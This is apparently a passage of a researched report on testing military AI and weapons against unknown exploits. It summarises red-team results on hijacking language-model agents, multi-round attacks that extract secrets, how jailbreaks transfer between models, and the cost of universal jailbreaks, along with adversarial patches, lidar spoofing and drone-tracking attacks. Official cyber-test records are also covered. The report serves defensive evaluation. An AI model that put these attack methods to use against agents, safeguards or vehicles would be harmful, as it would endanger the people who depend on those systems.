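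The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had resisted hijacking better than most models. The best existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. American and British red teams then developed new attacks using some of the user's tasks and tried them on others they had kept back. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they were not designed for, so an attacker may not need to know exactly how an owner uses an agent.

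CAISI also repeated its attacks, and the average success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57 per cent on one try to 80 per cent over 25 tries. If each try had a 57 per cent chance of success on every task, 25 tries would almost always have succeeded. The average reached only 80 per cent because some tasks were much harder to make the system perform than others, and those attacks stayed unreliable even when repeated.

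Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, separated the effect of repetition from the effect of learning. They set three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to attack one another and themselves in 21 scenarios, such as trying to extract a password. Each attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see how the defender had answered before. The defender started afresh every round. Each model defended itself in 315 such battles:

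| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in the first round | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

For the first two models, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the first-round success rate at about 1 per cent. Fifteen independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once about 13 per cent of the time, so repetition alone could in principle explain the rise. But Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three scenarios in which only some attackers could see their earlier attempts. With the same limit of 15 tries, attackers with a record won 13 of 36 battles and those without one won none, so success in those scenarios came from learning. The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth round, when Jain and colleagues stopped the main experiment to save computing costs.

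Results in some scenarios were much worse than the averages. In follow-up tests of 60 battles each, attackers extracted a secret from Opus 63 per cent of the time and got Gemini to accept a fabricated authority 78 per cent of the time. Opus never failed in the second scenario. As with the tape and netting, an enemy who knew about the worst scenario would choose it every time.

Fixes also worked unevenly. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to trust the original task over later additions. Across six scenarios, the attackers' success rate fell from 41 to 26 per cent. It fell to zero in two scenarios that involved fabricated authority and didn't change in the one that involved a secret.

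### How much attacker access matters

All these attackers could try out attacks on the system they wanted to defeat. Anderson's model of two searchers included a multiplier, g, for how much more an attacker can find per hour with a stolen design. Some of these experiments give a rough idea of its size.

Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful attacks. The messages worked again 67.2 per cent of the time against the model they had been developed on, but only 11.8 per cent of the time against the other two models. If two attackers find attacks at the same rate, one who can practise on the real model would therefore get nearly six working attacks for every one that an attacker with a substitute gets.

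In Go the gap was wider. The ring attacker won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo, but only 6.1 per cent against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never played. It therefore won about 16 to 28 times as often against KataGo. The human expert did much better with the same idea, beating both Leela Zero and KataGo even when each searched 100,000 positions a move. An attack copied to a new target may work badly even when someone who understands the underlying weakness could exploit it there.

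Extra knowledge of a system sometimes hardly helps an attacker. MELON's inventors relied on attackers not knowing about a hidden second run of the model, but attackers without that knowledge still succeeded 76 per cent of the time. Full knowledge of the design raised this only to 95 per cent. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, attacked a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 without its defences. Two of their methods used the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers, and a third used only the answers. The third succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time in most settings and generally needed fewer queries, so the method evidently mattered more than the access. An effective attack cost less than $10 to develop.

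These experiments put g anywhere from just over 1 to nearly 30, and they mostly measure whether a finished attack still works, not how quickly someone finds it. The ratios also leave out another advantage of having a copy of the system. About one in eight attacks built on a substitute will work on the real target, and an enemy needs a copy to find out in private, before a war, which ones they are.

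The choice of substitute also matters. In Jain and colleagues' replays, attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same pattern among more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, and attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. If this holds for other systems, an enemy without access to a military model would do well to develop attacks on the most robust public one, and the risk would be greatest for an army whose own model is weaker than the public one.

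### A price instead of a pass

Some recent systems have held up much better. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) measures what an attacker would have to spend to find a *universal jailbreak*, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit behind much of the Go work, built a toolkit that automatically recombines the components of known jailbreaks, then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models.

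FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. An attack on Grok that worked in every field cost $58, and one that worked for hacking alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimates that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000. The strongest of these safeguards came from more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence. This result is evidence against concluding from the 12 broken defences that all defence is hopeless.

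FAR.AI acknowledges that the testing doesn't prove the two models are secure. FAR.AI held back some known attacks and assumed an attacker with little expertise. For some models, skilled attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as less skilled attackers did.

The $58 is a firm upper limit on the cost of breaking Grok, because a working attack exists at that price. The $14,000 is a lower limit only for attackers who use this toolkit or something similar, and an attacker with a better idea might spend less. Fuzzing's estimates of undiscovered flaws have the same restriction.

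A price is still easier to defend than a claim that a system is secure, which covers every possible attack, including those that nobody has thought of. A price is tied to a particular attacker, set of tools and amount of effort, and another team can refute it by producing a cheaper attack. Owners can also compare it with what their enemies are likely to spend. A price of $14,000 may well deter a lone criminal, but it would not deter a state that wants to disable a fleet of drones.

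Defenders can make a system harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more computing to gain each extra percentage point of wins against retrained versions of KataGo than against the original. They thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting the program require too much computing to be practical. Shi and colleagues made Gemini more resistant to attack by training it on attacks, without noticeably reducing its performance on other tasks. But they say it is impossible to claim that the model is truly robust, because nobody can list every possible attack.

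The effort needed to break a system can also fall after the test. According to the UK AI Security Institute, one set of safeguards went through about 3,700 hours of human testing before an automated attack succeeded. Any estimate of that effort therefore needs a date, and an army that keeps a weapon for 20 years would have to keep updating the estimate.

### From games and chatbots to weapons

None of these experiments attacked a military system, but they are evidence against the common inference that a system which resists known attacks will probably resist new ones. That inference failed for a game program, image classifiers and language models, which have little in common except that they learned from data. Military systems trained in similar ways are probably no exception, though their owners may test and protect them better than the inventors of academic defences do theirs.

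The experimenters had access to their targets that an enemy may lack. The Go attackers played as many games as they liked against a copy of KataGo, and Nasr and colleagues queried each defended system as often as they needed. An enemy can't query a drone that is still in its owner's warehouse. The high success rates are therefore most relevant to an enemy who has captured a drone or stolen its model, while the transfer results are a better guide to what an enemy could do without either.

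An owner may also notice repeated attempts. When Jain and colleagues let the defender remember earlier rounds, attacks succeeded 31 per cent of the time instead of 57 per cent. An army could watch for repeated probing of a model in its headquarters, but it would not see an enemy practising on a stolen copy.

Language models that help staff plan strikes are the military AI systems most similar to those attacked in the experiments. Central Command's use of Claude to rank targets in Iran is one example. If such a model reads intercepted messages or public posts, the enemy can write some of its input, which is all the access needed to hijack an agent. The potential damage depends on what the model can do without a person's approval, which varies between headquarters.

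The attack drone's situation is less like these experiments. A Go move or a line of text reaches the program exactly as the attacker entered it, but the drone's shaking camera has to capture a strip of tape on a turret from a distance, through rain and in changing light.

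## Field trials: whether laboratory attacks work on real sensors and vehicles

A pattern of tape that fools the attack drone's program on a computer may still fail in the field. The drone may be too far away for its camera to make out the tape. Fog or glare may change the colours, and the drone may approach from an angle the enemy didn't plan for. A second sensor, such as a thermal camera, may detect the tank anyway. The enemy may have designed the pattern for last year's version of the program. If an exploit had an independent 60 per cent chance of surviving each of these five obstacles, it would survive all five only about 8 per cent of the time. On this view, most secret exploits would fail when the enemy used them.

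### RAND's Jeep in the desert

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, made the fullest early case for this objection. In their scenario for the RAND Corporation, the US military uses cameras, radar images and intercepted communications to look for a valuable enemy vehicle. AI searches all three sources, people check whatever it flags, and the enemy tries to keep the AI from detecting the vehicle.

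Researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 120 metres. They fixed printed *patches*, patterns computed to confuse a detection program, to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the three detection programs being tested. When they pasted the patches into stored pictures, detection fell to nearly zero for all three. Outdoors, the patches sometimes kept a program from outlining the Jeep correctly, but they stopped working once the drone climbed above about 30 metres, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Military aircraft may watch from as far away as 250 kilometres, and at such distances a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field.

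Zhang and colleagues add that a detector is harder to fool on video than in a photograph. At 30 frames a second, a patch that works 99 per cent of the time still allows a correct detection about every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to track a vehicle. They note that this assumes the errors in different frames are unrelated. Successive frames show the same patch from nearly the same angle, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between correct detections could be much longer.

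Their results for the other two sensors were also discouraging for an attacker using sophisticated methods. In a simulation, putting small metal reflectors on vehicles cut a radar detector's score from 57 to 32, but retraining on pictures with reflectors restored it to 56. A computed attack on a program that recognises speakers lowered its accuracy from 82 to 70 per cent, and the distortion didn't survive a radio transmission. Simply recording the voice at a lower sampling rate cut accuracy to 32 per cent.

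Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, partly because cheaper and cruder methods work better. This is a good reason to worry less about patches the size of a football field, but it offers little reassurance about exploits in general. If an army's speech program fails on low-quality recordings, that is a serious weakness even if the enemy found it without any mathematics. The study also did not cover decoys or attackers who break into the network.

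RAND also recommended combining different kinds of sensor, since a printed patch does nothing to radar, but the study describes how this can go wrong. In 2018, an Uber test car with a camera, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly even though nobody was attacking the car, so a majority vote would have failed too.

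### Printed patterns seen from above

Two studies from 2026 repeated the Jeep experiment in different forms, and their results point in different directions.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a detection program they knew completely. They printed a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for a car's roof and strips 3.2 metres long to lay around the car. They filmed cars from a building about 40 metres high and from a drone at about 60 metres, collecting more than 7,000 frames.

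In tests on a computer, the strips worked best, cutting the program's confidence that it was looking at a vehicle by 86 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the roof sheet. Outdoors, the roof sheet worked better. Viewed from the building, cars with a roof sheet reduced the program's confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of normal, while those with strips reduced it to 43 or 75 per cent. From the drone, confidence with a roof sheet ranged from 21 per cent of normal in one test in the shade to 75 per cent in one in the sun.

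So a printed pattern can have a large effect from twice the height at which RAND's patches stopped working. But an attacker who relied on the computer results would have chosen the strips, the worse option. Woo and Lee compared the patched cars with bare ones, so some of the outdoor effect may come from covering a roof with any printed sheet. In their computer tests, a random pattern on the roof cut confidence by 29 per cent.

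In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) compared each computed pattern with an ordinary object of the same size to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of adding any object. They limited the patterns to colours their printer could reproduce. Against four detection programs, the pattern's success rate was never more than 2.6 percentage points higher than the ordinary object's.

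The attack did better against programs that label every pixel of a picture, but only at close range. In simulated flights almost directly overhead, a two-metre decal hid the vehicle from one such program 69 per cent of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but only 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, the decal's success rate fell from 29 per cent when the camera was nearly overhead to zero when it was more than 60 degrees from overhead.

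Much of this weakness came from requiring one pattern to work on every vehicle from every position. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate pattern for each of 24 pictures, all 24 succeeded, even when limited to printable colours. The general-purpose decal succeeded on 42 per cent of the same pictures. No attacker can know the exact picture in advance, so the first result is an upper limit on success in the field. Still, hiding a parked launcher from a satellite with a known orbit is much easier than hiding a moving tank from a drone.

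Finally, they printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model cars and took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without it. They detected no effect, but with so few pairs they could only put the success rate below 13.3 per cent. Their simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, so the trial could not rule out the predicted effect. For the same reason, a small trial in which a weapon shows no failures is weak evidence that the weapon is secure.

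### Drones in flight and false laser echoes

Other researchers have attacked finished products without knowing their internal workings. *Tracking drones* use a camera to follow a chosen person or vehicle. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes a pattern that tricks such a drone into flying too close to its target. The attack deceived all three consumer drones tested, with ten flights for each. The researchers used it to capture one drone and crash another. They had designed their patterns on models they could inspect, and even the pattern that carried over best worked on other models only 18.2 per cent of the time on average. Despite that low rate, they found a pattern that worked on products they could buy and test.

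*Banshee* (2026) reports an attack that uses sound to disturb the motorised mount that keeps a drone's camera steady, making the tracking program lose its target or lock on to a different one. The researchers prepared the attack on a substitute tracking program, then tested it on a high-end drone whose software is secret. It switched the target in an average of 79.1 per cent of bench and flight trials, and had a 95.5 per cent success rate in disabling the tracking. Background noise caused some failures, and some versions of the attack required direct contact with the drone, which an enemy would find very hard to arrange in combat.

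Robots and driverless cars often find their position by matching lidar measurements to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used false laser echoes to cause position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular positioning programs. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that an attacker can also deceive lidar with ordinary mirrors, although its road tests covered only clear, dry weather, low speeds and one family of sensors.

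A vehicle can sometimes complete its mission even when an attack deceives one of its sensors. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on driverless vehicles, traces how each error spreads through the rest of the system. When false echoes hide an object, for example, the car crashes into it only if the car relies mainly on lidar, the deception is nearly continuous and the object is close. An attack that meets these conditions on a test track may not meet them against a vehicle that gives equal weight to radar.

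Consistent with the objection, field conditions therefore weaken many exploits, especially printed patterns viewed from high up. Attacks on lidar and on a drone's stabilised camera have worked on real hardware, at least at short range. None of these trials involved a military system with its owner's countermeasures in place.

### The Marines' seventh day

Enemies can also evade a learned system without computing anything. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes one case in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to train it to recognize people.

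On the seventh day, the engineers put the robot carrying the system in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged the eight Marines to touch it without being detected. The system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another held the branches of a fir tree in front of him.

A scripted test would probably have produced a good score, because the system had learned from people walking and the testers would have varied the light, distance and walking speed, which they expected to matter. They would have included the box only if someone had thought of it. In the open-ended trial, which took one day, the Marines had a goal and chose their own means of reaching it. They had also spent six days watching the system work, which is more access than most enemies get.

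The obstacles that made RAND's patches fail hardly matter here, because a box hides a person's shape at any distance, while a patch depends on fine detail that a distant camera can't resolve.

The story is weak evidence about current systems. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do even in 2023. A DARPA spokesperson, quoted in Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), called the robot an early prototype and said that the next experiment "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment". The spokesperson didn't say whether anyone in that experiment was free to cheat.

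### SABER: attacking military AI under field conditions

DARPA now has a programme to run such trials systematically, called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model, so their findings might not carry over to military operations. SABER is building a red team to find out whether they do. DARPA's *SABER* page describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown", which supports neither RAND's reassurance nor the alarm RAND was responding to.

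Contractors devise the attacks, and a government team carries them out against existing vehicles and drones operated by other teams. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also attack the sensors, data links, training data or surroundings, so the red team may combine printed patterns with hacking and jamming.

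Bastian (2025), *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, describes two planned exercises of nine months each. In one, a driverless ground vehicle crosses rough terrain while the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the other, a drone flies reconnaissance or strike missions and the red team tries to make them fail. Each exercise includes four experiments, which last at least seven days each according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The red team will work with several levels of access, from the full design to almost nothing. If DARPA publishes a comparison of the results across these levels, it will be the best evidence yet of how much a stolen design helps an attacker outside the laboratory.

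The programme scores the red team by

R = 1 ÷ (θ₁ × P + θ₂ × T + θ₃ × C)

P is the share of its normal performance that the target keeps under attack. T and C are the time and money needed to create the attack, both on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. Suppose a vehicle that averages 20 kilometres an hour slows to 5, so P is 0.25. If the weights are equal and T and C are both 0.5, R is 2.4. If the team later achieves the same slowdown with half the time and money, R rises to 4.

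Bastian wants the red team's score to be 40 per cent above its starting level by the fourth experiment. If the team reaches that target, the same vehicle will look easier to attack in the ninth month than in the first, even if nobody has changed it. An owner who stopped testing after the first experiment would have underestimated how vulnerable the vehicle was.

SABER was still at an early stage in 2026. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. BidPulsar, which republishes government notices, lists a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. No results from the exercises appear to be public. Participants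 need a security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication, so outsiders may never see the details.

A question in the FAQ names RACER, a DARPA programme for driverless off-road vehicles, as the source of the ground vehicle, and DARPA doesn't correct this in its answer. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reports that DARPA declared RACER's software ready for military units in January, a few weeks before the first of these SABER contracts. SABER excludes generative AI, so it won't test language models that help choose targets.

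### What the attacker doesn't know

An enemy with a secret exploit has usually never tried it on the real, current system. To be 95 per cent confident that the exploit works at least nine times in ten, the enemy would need 29 successes in a row, by the same reasoning that gives testers their 3/n rule. Those trials would also have to match wartime conditions. Rehearsing outdoors on a proving ground might reveal the exploit to a satellite, while rehearsing inside a hangar leaves out the weather and most of the distance.

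Software updates make it less certain that an exploit will still work. If each update had a one-in-five chance of breaking an exploit, the exploit would have only a 33 per cent chance of surviving five updates. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an owner who notices an attack can have the model retrained against it. They expect a countermeasure to take days to weeks to develop, and the new software to take hours to send out. An attacker may therefore have only a few weeks to use an exploit after the owner notices it.

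But the owner may take a long time to notice an attack. When a drone fails to report a tank, its operator sees an empty field, and Zhang and colleagues concede that detecting such an attack depends partly on luck. Retraining may also stop only the exact pattern the enemy used, as happened repeatedly with KataGo.

RAND's own figures suggest that an ordinary update is less of a protection than it seems. The study attacked a small image classifier that was right 73 per cent of the time, varying what the attacker knew about it:

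| What the attacker knows | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The network's design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker with an old version of a model is in much the same position as one who knows the design but not the new parameters. In this experiment, such an attacker did nearly as much damage as one who knew everything. The attacks were digital and could alter every pixel. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the uniformity of the pictures helped the less informed attackers. They also tried keeping spare models to replace one whose parameters an enemy had stolen. Splitting the training data three ways made each model weaker, and accuracy under the least informed attack fell from 18 per cent to between 10 and 12 per cent.

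An enemy who captures a drone can remove much of the remaining doubt about whether an exploit works by testing it on the actual camera and computer. The enemy still can't test changes the owner has made since the capture, which before a war could amount to several years of updates. Once fighting starts, it can test newer drones that come down on its side of the front line.

The enemy can also tolerate failed patterns. Suppose each pattern of tape has an 18 per cent chance of working, about the best transfer rate in *FlyTrap*. An enemy who tries five unrelated patterns on different tanks has a 63 per cent chance that at least one works, and ten patterns raise the chance to 86 per cent. Tape is cheap, and a useless pattern usually leaves a tank no worse off. After a week of fighting, the enemy can copy whichever pattern was on the surviving tanks.

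The attacker's doubt about whether an exploit will work is more reassuring for some uses than for others. A government would be reckless to start an invasion on the assumption that the other side's drones will fail if it has never seen them fail. But it loses almost nothing by putting tape to fool the drones on tanks that it was going to send anyway. Owners can increase the doubt by updating their systems at irregular intervals and fielding a mix of versions, though this requires more testing.

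Doubt about whether an exploit will work lowers the average harm the owner should expect, but it doesn't limit the worst case. An exploit might have an 18 per cent chance of working against a fleet of 1,000 identical drones. Because the drones all run the same program, the exploit will probably either fail against nearly all of them or work against most of those exposed to it under the right conditions, rather than disable 180.

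## Official test records: what military red teams and threat-representative tests have found

Military testers routinely attack real weapons, which academic researchers rarely get to do. They also use secret intelligence and captured enemy equipment that researchers never see. The United States publishes an unusually detailed record of these tests because the law requires the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to report to Congress every year. The worst weaknesses stay secret, but the published reports describe how the tests work and how often systems fail them.

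### From an intelligence report to a test result

An army that wants to test whether its attack drone can still find tanks near an enemy jammer usually can't get the jammer, so it has to build a stand-in from what it knows.

Testing begins with intelligence on enemy weapons. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* describes a team of analysts and engineers, run jointly with the Defense Intelligence Agency, that supplies this information to testers. Its database covers about 3,380 threats, including torpedoes and surface-to-air missiles. Planners also work from an official threat document for the weapon they are testing. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the team reviewed one such document to account for weaknesses that AI, cloud computing and 5G networks introduce.

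Testers can include an enemy jammer in the test plan only if someone has detected, captured or predicted it. Prediction works fairly well for broad types of attack. An analyst who has read the research on lidar can expect an enemy to shine lasers at lidar sensors, even if no spy has reported this. But no analyst can predict which arrangement of tape an enemy laboratory has found to work.

Next, engineers need a *surrogate*, a stand-in for the threat. The best surrogate is the real equipment. The Pentagon has a programme for acquiring foreign equipment, and the TETRA team listed 50 priorities for it for fiscal 2026. Otherwise engineers build a copy or a computer simulation. In fiscal 2025 the team completed more than 50 detailed simulations of electronic warfare threats that react to what the American system does. A surrogate can reproduce only the behaviour that someone has recorded or worked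 out. If the enemy has never used one of the jammer's settings where anyone could listen, and nobody has taken a real jammer apart, the surrogate will lack that setting.

Analysts then compare the surrogate with the real threat and estimate how much they differ. The team supported 14 such efforts in fiscal 2025. The comparison catches engineering mistakes, such as a transmitter that is too weak. It is less useful for finding gaps in the intelligence, because engineers often have to check a surrogate against the same information they used to build it.

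The test also needs a range, meaning an area of land, sea or air where troops can safely fire weapons and jam signals. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* says American ranges are too small for many modern weapons and calls for more airspace and for corridors that connect the ranges. Some threats cannot be fully tested on a range. For example, safety, security and policy rules prevent full live testing against one important anti-satellite threat, so testers will have to rely on a model of it. Range time is scarce, and most of it goes to scenarios that planners wrote beforehand.

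Rules of engagement then limit what the testers may do. Common restrictions in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) include safety limits and networks that cyber testers may not touch. In large exercises, commanders allow the red team only "controlled, low-impact effects", because a more damaging attack could ruin the training. These rules can exclude even a well-known attack. They probably restrict new attacks even more, because nobody can tell the range safety officer what damage a new attack will do.

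Testers report what happened and whether the test was good enough to support a judgement. DOT&E rated the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations in fiscal 2025, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. The usual faults included too little data, unrealistic conditions and a tested version that differed from the one troops would get. These ratings help catch shoddy work, but DOT&E judges a test against the threats it knows about, so it can rate a test adequate even if the enemy has an exploit that nobody on the American side has imagined.

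The Army's Autonomous Transport System-Vehicle uses lidar to sense its surroundings. DOT&E reports that, in preparation for testing, its Center for Countermeasures has identified a way to imitate an enemy who uses lasers to degrade the lidar. This threat is realistic, and a vehicle that copes with it will be safer in war. But if one particular sequence of false echoes would make the vehicle's software detect a wall across the road, the laser test will reveal that flaw only if the testers happen to try that sequence.

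Testers can rely less on intelligence by varying a threat systematically. For missile defence, DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* recommends *parametric* targets, whose properties testers can change one by one. A target might fly a little faster than any missile the enemy has shown, or release its decoys later. This can expose weaknesses that matter against future missiles as well as current ones. But testers still choose which properties to vary, so they will leave out any that seem irrelevant.

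### Copying attackers from a catalogue

Cyber tests of American weapons usually have two stages. In the first, testers work with the system's engineers to look for weaknesses. In the second, a red team attacks while the crew tries to carry out its mission. DOT&E reports that a version of the Marines' Amphibious Combat Vehicle with a 30-millimetre cannon went through the first stage in June 2024 and the second in May 2025.

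To emulate a particular adversary, a red team needs to know how that adversary works. Planners often use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that the American nonprofit MITRE compiles from reports of real intrusions. It sorts the techniques by the attacker's goal, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords, and records which known groups have used each one.

An emulation team picks an adversary group, collects its techniques and arranges them into a plausible campaign. The team might send a crew member a malicious email, steal a password from that person's computer and use it to reach the mission-planning system. For each step, the team notes whether the defences blocked it and whether the crew noticed. The defenders can then fix the weaknesses that let steps succeed and run the campaign again.

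A good result is easy to misread because it covers only the techniques the testers tried. If defenders stop 36 of the 40 techniques in a campaign, they score 90 per cent. A technique that the enemy has kept secret isn't among the 40, so it doesn't affect the score. MITRE generally adds a technique after someone has caught an attacker using it and published the details, so testers have no entry to copy for a group that nobody has ever caught.

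MITRE keeps a similar catalogue, called ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems, including evasion and data poisoning. It draws on researchers' demonstrations as well as real incidents, so unlike a list of past intrusions, it can include an attack that no enemy is known to have used.

The catalogue's entries are broad categories. A single entry on altering an input to fool a model covers every possible pattern of tape and netting on a turret. If a red team tries one pattern, sees the drone recognise the tank and ticks off the entry, it has tested very little of what the entry covers. KataGo's developers knew about the ring attack and trained the program against it, but new versions of the attack still beat it. A catalogue of attacks on learned systems could therefore include every category while almost all the individual exploits remained undiscovered.

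Red teams don't have to stick to a catalogue, and the better ones improvise. Under a programme of long-running operations, American red teams keep their access to military networks after an exercise ends and use a foothold in one region to attack another. DOT&E counted six such campaigns in fiscal 2025, along with nine missions in which teams entered, or tried to enter, secure buildings to enable a cyberattack. Both make the testers more like a state attacker, who can wait for years.

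### The 2018 review of weapon cyber tests

The best-known public account of such tests is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO examined reports on selected weapons that the Pentagon tested between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials from nine major programmes. It chose the nine to cover every service and several types of weapon, so the results don't show what proportion of all weapons had the same problems.

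Testers routinely found weaknesses that could stop a weapon from doing its job. They took control of systems with fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of basic mistakes such as badly managed passwords and unencrypted communications. In one test, a team of two gained full control of a weapon system in a day. In another, testers found that a programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws identified in an earlier assessment.

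Programme officials nevertheless believed that their systems were secure, and they dismissed some results as unrealistic because the testers had received information and access that a real attacker would lack. Officials at the National Security Agency replied that a real attacker doesn't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra access helps make up for those limits. This is a good reply, because an enemy who spends three years stealing a design document ends up with much the same knowledge as a tester who gets it on the first morning.

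GAO concluded that the flaws the Pentagon knew about were probably only a fraction of the total. The Pentagon had not tested every programme, and the tests it ran did not include the full range of threats. Known flaws therefore give a minimum for the number of weaknesses in a system, but not a maximum.

The review is partly out of date, since its tests are between nine and 14 years old and most predate a series of reforms. It mainly covered weapons still in development, whose engineers may have fixed the flaws before troops received them. It also dealt with ordinary computer faults and hardly covered learned systems. The faults were so basic that an enemy would hardly have needed a secret exploit. If the Pentagon has since fixed the passwords and encrypted the communications, the remaining flaws will be fewer but harder to find, like the bugs left after Brian fixes the easy ones in Anderson's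 example.

### A gap between red teams and state attackers

Later reports suggest that defences improved but that American red teams remained weaker than the states they were meant to imitate. The test office's findings for fiscal 2018, as summarised by the trade publication MeriTalk, drew on about 120 tests and assessments. Some red teams were finding it harder to break in, but the office thought this progress was not keeping pace with foreign attackers. It also saw a gap between its red teams and an *advanced persistent threat*, a skilled and patient attacker that usually works for a state.

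A year later, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* described the gap as "widening". DOT&E's fiscal 2020 summary rated critical missions as still at high risk of disruption by cyberattack. In fiscal 2022, according to DOT&E, shortages of money and staff continued to limit how well red teams could portray a hostile state.

By fiscal 2025 the red teams were again finding it harder to get into networks and stay there, and DOT&E wanted them to have more resources. The defences may have improved, or the red teams may have fallen behind. If the red teams had fallen behind, the test would have become less sensitive, and a state attacker might still get in easily.

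The published reports don't separate these explanations, but an experiment could. If the same red team attacked a copy of a network as it stood five years ago and got in as easily as before, its skills would not have declined, and the new defences would explain the change. Testers could also plant flaws of known difficulty and count how many the team finds each year.

The headline figures have a similar problem. DOT&E judged six of the 12 systems it assessed in fiscal 2025 to be survivable, meaning able to withstand attack, compared with 40 of 132 in the previous nine years. The rate rose from 30 to 50 per cent, but if the true rate had stayed at 30 per cent, six or more of 12 systems would still be judged survivable about one time in eight. The 12 were also different weapons from those assessed in earlier years. Systems that fell short did so mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack.

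In the same year, the office found only four of 11 systems fully effective at their missions. The tests do find problems, so a pass means something.

### Stand-ins that lag behind the enemy

Poor surrogates for enemy weapons can spoil a test even when the threat is known. DOT&E reports that enemies are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce accurate, validated models of them. Recent electronic warfare programmes to protect ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated. The Navy lacks a mobile target that accurately imitates a diesel-electric submarine. The Army has no fighter aircraft of its own to represent enemy aircraft in tests of air-defence sensors, because its previous ones have moved elsewhere.

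In missile defence, DOT&E has warned since fiscal 2021 that foreign missiles are developing faster than the targets and simulations that represent them. The Missile Defense Agency, which builds most of the system, often designs flight tests more to demonstrate a new capability than to be operationally realistic. Nobody has yet rigorously tested the whole network's resistance to cyberattack under realistic conditions. Testers have examined individual radars and command posts, but an enemy could also attack the connections between them.

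The testers know about these gaps, and money could close many of them. Better surrogates would let an owner say much more about known threats. They would help less with unknown ones, though a captured jammer might have settings that nobody knew existed.

Testers learn from combat what their plans left out. The Missile Defense Agency has closely analysed how its systems performed in recent fighting, including Iranian missile attacks on Israel. DOT&E calls the analysis highly valuable, partly because it identified features that should be added to the test programme. But testers don't always get combat data. DOT&E has no access to the US Army's data on how Patriot air-defence systems have performed against Russian attacks in Ukraine.

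### The rules for testing military AI

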